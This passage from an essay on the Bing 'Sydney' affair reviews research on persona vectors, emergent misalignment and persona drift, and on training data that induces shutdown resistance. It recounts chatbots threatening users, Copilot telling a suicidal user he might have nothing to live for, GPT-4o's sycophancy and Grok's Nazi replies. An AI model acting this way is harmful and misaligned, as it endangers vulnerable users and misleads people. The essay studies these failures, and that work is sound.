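Researchers have since used the same method to study character, by finding a pattern of activations, changing it and checking whether the text changes. Chen and colleagues did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues built on that work in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) and describe the patterns as useful for both monitoring a trait and strengthening or weakening it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed a pattern for "evil" through a model's main training and found that it changed most in the early part. This supports Neubig and Walsh, because it means that a model can have a hostile character available before any company turns it into a chatbot. The paper fits Sydney less well in one respect, because attacks on people who issue a challenge,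 which are close to what happened in the *Avatar* quarrel, were rare among the four kinds of evil it distinguished.

Fine-tuning provides more surprising evidence. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) showed that training GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to write insecure computer code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on about 200 examples of good behaviour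 undid the damage from insecure code. The researchers defined misalignment as intent to harm or control people, or promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so Sydney's threats would have counted but a wish for more power alone would not.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four smaller public models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice, 17% to 35% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on harmless advice from the same fields. Strengthening a single feature in one model raised the rate to 62%. The team searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most strongly and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation.

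The next step complicates this seemingly strong support for imitation. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the human-written pages, the misalignment rate never exceeded 5%, and at its highest the model was also incoherent in about a third of its answers. Question-and-answer pairs that another AI had written from the same material produced rates of up to 10%. Daudet's idea that aggressive exchanges in the training text caused the trouble is therefore too simple, at least for fine-tuning. The hostile character may come from human writing, but something else has to connect it to the chatbot's role.

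In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) base a general theory on this connection between imitation and improvisation. In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters during its main training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Sydney would then be a case in which Microsoft and OpenAI selected the wrong character or did not hold the model firmly enough to the right one.

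### Drift in long conversations

*The Assistant Axis* comes closest to Sydney's circumstances because it studies chatbots that lose their usual character without being trained to. Lu and colleagues asked three public models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a demon. The difference between the models' average activations in these roles and in their ordinary helpful character gave the researchers a scale, the Assistant Axis, on which they could place any reply.

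The researchers next had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages that caused drift included emotional confessions and demands that the model stop hedging and reflect on its own nature. Roose's questions about rules, feelings and a shadow self were similar. Some of the models' replies also resembled Sydney's. One model, Qwen, told a lonely user, "I will be with you forever".

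Drift made harmful replies more likely but did not guarantee them. In a separate test on harmful questions, distance from the usual character correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual character, but the demon gave more harmful answers. When the researchers stopped the activations of two models from moving too far along the axis, harmful replies to prompts designed to corrupt the character fell by nearly 60%. This suggests that position on the axis is a cause of the harm.

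The experiments only partly support Microsoft's explanation, because the length of a conversation mattered less than its content. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but it predicted very little about how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, Qwen had agreed to play a criminal information broker, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it most of the way back to its usual character. A question about buying a rake briefly did the same for Sydney. Bing's chatbot seems to have been harder to bring back, though, since questions about films and programming languages did not work.

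In other experiments, conversation length matters more. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 experiment found that Meta's LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. The suggested reason, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the model gives less weight to its system prompt as the conversation grows. This agrees with McGregor's account, and with Willison's insofar as one side of the conflict gets weaker. But a well-trained chatbot should fall back on polite defaults when its system prompt loses influence, so this effect alone would make Sydney dull.

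What users type also changes as conversations get longer. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) looked at conversations with at least twelve user messages and found insults and threats in 0.53% of users' second messages and 1.25% of their twelfth. Someone who only counted turns could therefore attribute the effect of angry users to conversation length, although abuse was still rare at the twelfth message.

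The idea that the chatbot mirrored its users' tone has less support. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) compared GPT-4's answers to the same requests in different emotional tones. The model tended to "rebound" to a neutral or positive tone rather than simply match the user's mood. Bing also ran on GPT-4, so a tendency to mirror hostility is apparently not built into the technology. But OpenAI had two more years to train the model by 2025, and the study tested differently worded requests, not a two-hour conversation. Still, the result makes it more likely that the fine-tuning of Bing's version was at fault, as Narayanan and Marcus suspected.

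### Unexpected effects of training

Marcus's guess that the safety training had failed on a new model is hard to test without Microsoft's records, but research on fine-tuning has made similar surprises much easier to believe. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for innocent-looking training data with an unexpected effect on behaviour. The system found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Many contained only about 150 questions and answers. The search used a very small model, but many of the effects carried over to larger models and to models from other companies.

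The team showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time. Because the system looked for surprising cases, these figures do not measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. Ye and colleagues do cite an example from a real product, a set of business-skills data that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company found only after release. If specialists can read the training data and still do little better than chance, Microsoft could have fine-tuned its chatbot in good faith in 2022 without knowing how it would behave.

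## How well fixes made after release have worked

On 17 February 2023, Microsoft announced a limit on how long people could talk to the chatbot. The limit did not change the model itself, and Microsoft gradually relaxed it over the next few months.

### Shorter chats

Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and said the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns. It also had users clear the context at the end of each session so that an earlier argument could not carry over into the next chat.

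Users also noticed a change that day that Microsoft's post did not mention: the chatbot would no longer discuss itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. A Bloomberg reporter tested this the following week in an article published by the South China Morning Post as *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* (2023). When the reporter thanked the chatbot for being so cheerful, Bing offered suggested follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" Clicking that question ended the conversation. The reporter asked, "Did I say something wrong?" and got several blank replies. Mentioning the name "Sydney" also stopped the chatbot from responding. Bing was suggesting questions it would not answer, which looks like the result of a hurried fix. A Microsoft spokesperson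 said only that the company had updated the service several times and would keep adjusting its limits.

Microsoft also rewrote the system prompt so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user. That would have cut short the argument over *Avatar*, but the chatbot would still have given Curious_Evolver the wrong date.

On 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and began testing a setting that let users choose between short, search-focused answers and longer, chattier ones (*The new Bing and Edge*). Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported the next two increases, to 10 turns per session and 120 per day, then to 15 and 150. By mid-March the limits were 20 and 200, where they stayed until 1 June, when Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of engineering and product for Bing, announced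 an increase to 30 and 300, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

Sources disagree about what the daily limit counted. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's odd behaviour, gave the first two limits as 50 and 60 sessions, and Microsoft's own phrase "60 total chats" was ambiguous. The difference is large, since 50 sessions of five turns would be 250 messages. But Microsoft's first announcement explicitly set the limit at 50 turns, and its release notes for the June increase also described the 300 as turns. A user who reached the session limit every time could therefore hold ten full conversations a day in both February and June.

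Many testers disliked the restrictions. PiunikaWeb (2023) collected posts with the hashtag #FreeSydney, some of them jokes ("She was a good Bing"). One user complained that Microsoft had "totally" lobotomised Sydney, and argued that people who can't talk to a chatbot in some situations will use it less in all situations. An online petition, *#FreeSydney* (2023), gathered 1,661 signatures. Its author called Sydney "a child like weirdo" and found Microsoft's decision understandable, but wanted the company to preserve a version for the sake of internet history. The petition dates from 15 February, two days before the cap, yet it complains that Microsoft had already "gutted" Sydney, so either Microsoft had made earlier changes or the author later revised the text.

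On the day of the petition, Microsoft had described "social entertainment" as a promising use of the chatbot that it hadn't fully foreseen. The five-turn limit made that use nearly impossible.

### What a turn limit can do

Suppose that every turn has a 1% chance of producing a hostile reply, whatever came before it. The figure is invented, but it shows why a limit might help. The chance of at least one hostile reply is:

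- over 5 turns, 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%;
- over 50 turns, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

But someone who uses all 50 daily turns in ten short chats also has a 39% chance of seeing a hostile reply by the end of the day. If turns were independent, splitting a long chat into short ones would help only by making some people stop sooner.

Real turns are not independent, because each reply stays in the context and affects the next one. Suppose instead that the chance of a hostile reply is 0.1% on the first turn of a chat and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further turn. A single chat of 50 turns then has about a 73% chance of producing at least one hostile reply. Splitting those turns into ten chats of five, with the context cleared between chats, lowers the chance to about 14%. Most of the benefit in this example comes from clearing the context.

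A five-turn limit would have spared Roose the declarations of love, which began after about an hour, but it would not have helped von Hagen, who received his threat in answer to a single question. Popular Science noted that a limit also makes it harder to talk a chatbot past its guardrails, since doing so often takes a series of messages.

The cap on chat length reduced people's exposure to the fault without removing it, and some users could still bring the Sydney persona back. Yet by June Microsoft allowed chats of 30 turns, twice the length at which it had first reported trouble, and let people continue old conversations that had reached the previous limit. The company evidently thought it had fixed something else in the meantime. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reported that the model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results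 and users' messages, and that Microsoft had added tags to keep track of who said what. If long chats were safer by June, the tags may have helped more than the cap. Outsiders can't tell whether either worked, because Microsoft's announcements gave no rate of hostile replies before or after the changes.

### Testing on the public

Microsoft said it could have found these problems only by releasing the chatbot. Kevin Scott told Roose that they "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*). Mehdi told NPR that the company had not expected hours-long conversations about personal matters and did not regret the release. In its post of 21 February, Microsoft wrote that internal testing would not typically find such "long and intricate" sessions, and that it had released a limited preview to find them.

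This argument is good for very rare faults. If one long chat in a million went wrong, no company could hire enough testers to find it. But if one in a thousand did, 3,000 long chats would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a hundred paid testers could hold 30 chats each. Several reporters got disturbing replies within ten days of the launch, so the rate in long, personal chats was probably closer to one in a thousand than one in a million. Roose's method, asking questions for two hours, didn't require unusual skill either.

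Narayanan accepted part of Microsoft's case. He told NPR, in a report WHYY carried, that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may take so long that competitors undercut it, and that it is "very unclear" where to draw the line. But he said Microsoft's launch was "not a responsible way to release a product" that would interact with so many people. Competition explains the hurry but does little to justify it, since Microsoft stood to gain from an early launch while its users received the chatbot's threats.

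The preview had a waiting list, and Microsoft acted within ten days, which is better than a full launch and a slow response. But a company can learn from the public only if someone reads what users report, and Microsoft had apparently missed Gupta's complaint.

### Copilot in February 2024

Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot and built it into Windows and Office. Davalos and Bass (2024) reported in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that it was again producing similar replies a year after the Sydney affair. One user, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, asked it not to use emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more, then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him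 that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he did not.

Microsoft said that it had strengthened its safety filters. It blamed a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and said people would not see such replies in intended use. Fraser denied having done anything "particularly sneaky or tricky", and his question supports him, because it was not disguised. Davalos and Bass described a real trick, in which a user presents a request for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a story. The message about emojis is harder to judge, because it could as easily be a dare as a sincere request. But someone in real distress might well type what Fraser typed, and a chatbot for the general public has to handle it. Limiting the number of turns would not have helped Fraser, because the chatbot went from encouragement to cruelty within a single reply.

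Two weeks earlier, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose had complained of nearly the opposite problem. He wrote that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" and that other companies had then removed anything resembling a strong personality from their chatbots. He had heard that engineers at one company made "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" their top priority for a coming release. He thought Copilot was so dull that it should have been called "Larry From Accounting". He did not want Sydney back and thought Microsoft had been right to withdraw it, but he regretted that companies had come to see blandness as the only safe choice.

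Roose probably overstated the effect of his column, since he also mentioned cautious corporate customers, regulators and lawsuits, any of which could have pushed companies in the same direction. The replies to Fraser suggest that the choice between safe and interesting was less clear than it seemed, because Roose found Copilot disappointingly boring, yet it could still be cruel to someone who asked about suicide.

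### Flattery, hate speech and goblins

Some of the best-documented failures since then have come from attempts to give chatbots more agreeable or distinctive personalities. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, meant to make its default personality "more intuitive and effective" (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version flattered people excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

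OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days in a product with 500 million weekly users. Microsoft had a harder problem in 2023 because the new Bing had only just launched and had no well-tested earlier version to restore.

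The episode also complicates Microsoft's argument for public testing. Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add one and to treat personality faults as a reason to block a release.

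Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed more seriously. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made some Nazi references unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted xAI's explanation. An update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, and it was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company experimented with the instructions and identified three lines as the cause: Grok was not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and was to keep its reply engaging. As a result, it matched the hate speech in the threads it joined. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

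Microsoft had also said that its model reflected the user's tone, and Sydney's system prompt had also included an instruction to give engaging replies. xAI's diagnosis is better supported because the company tested which lines produced the behaviour, though the results come only from xAI. Calling the code "deprecated" explains how the lines returned, but not why anyone had written them. Musk's explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", doesn't account for the unprompted replies.

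The most useful comparison from 2026 was almost harmless. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where OpenAI had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That works out to roughly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to the other personalities.

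OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after GPT-5.1 came out, and removed the faulty reward. But the habit of mentioning goblins also appeared in early testing of GPT-5.5. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* found that the system prompt for OpenAI's coding agent twice included an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Grok's Nazi slogans lasted hours and ChatGPT's flattery lasted days, partly because anyone could see that something was wrong. A single goblin in an answer could seem charming, which gave the habit time to get into later models.

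A company's announcement of a fix is also weak evidence that the fix works. In January 2026, after a worldwide backlash over sexualised images of women and children, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, DW reported. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports suggesting that it had not yet done so.
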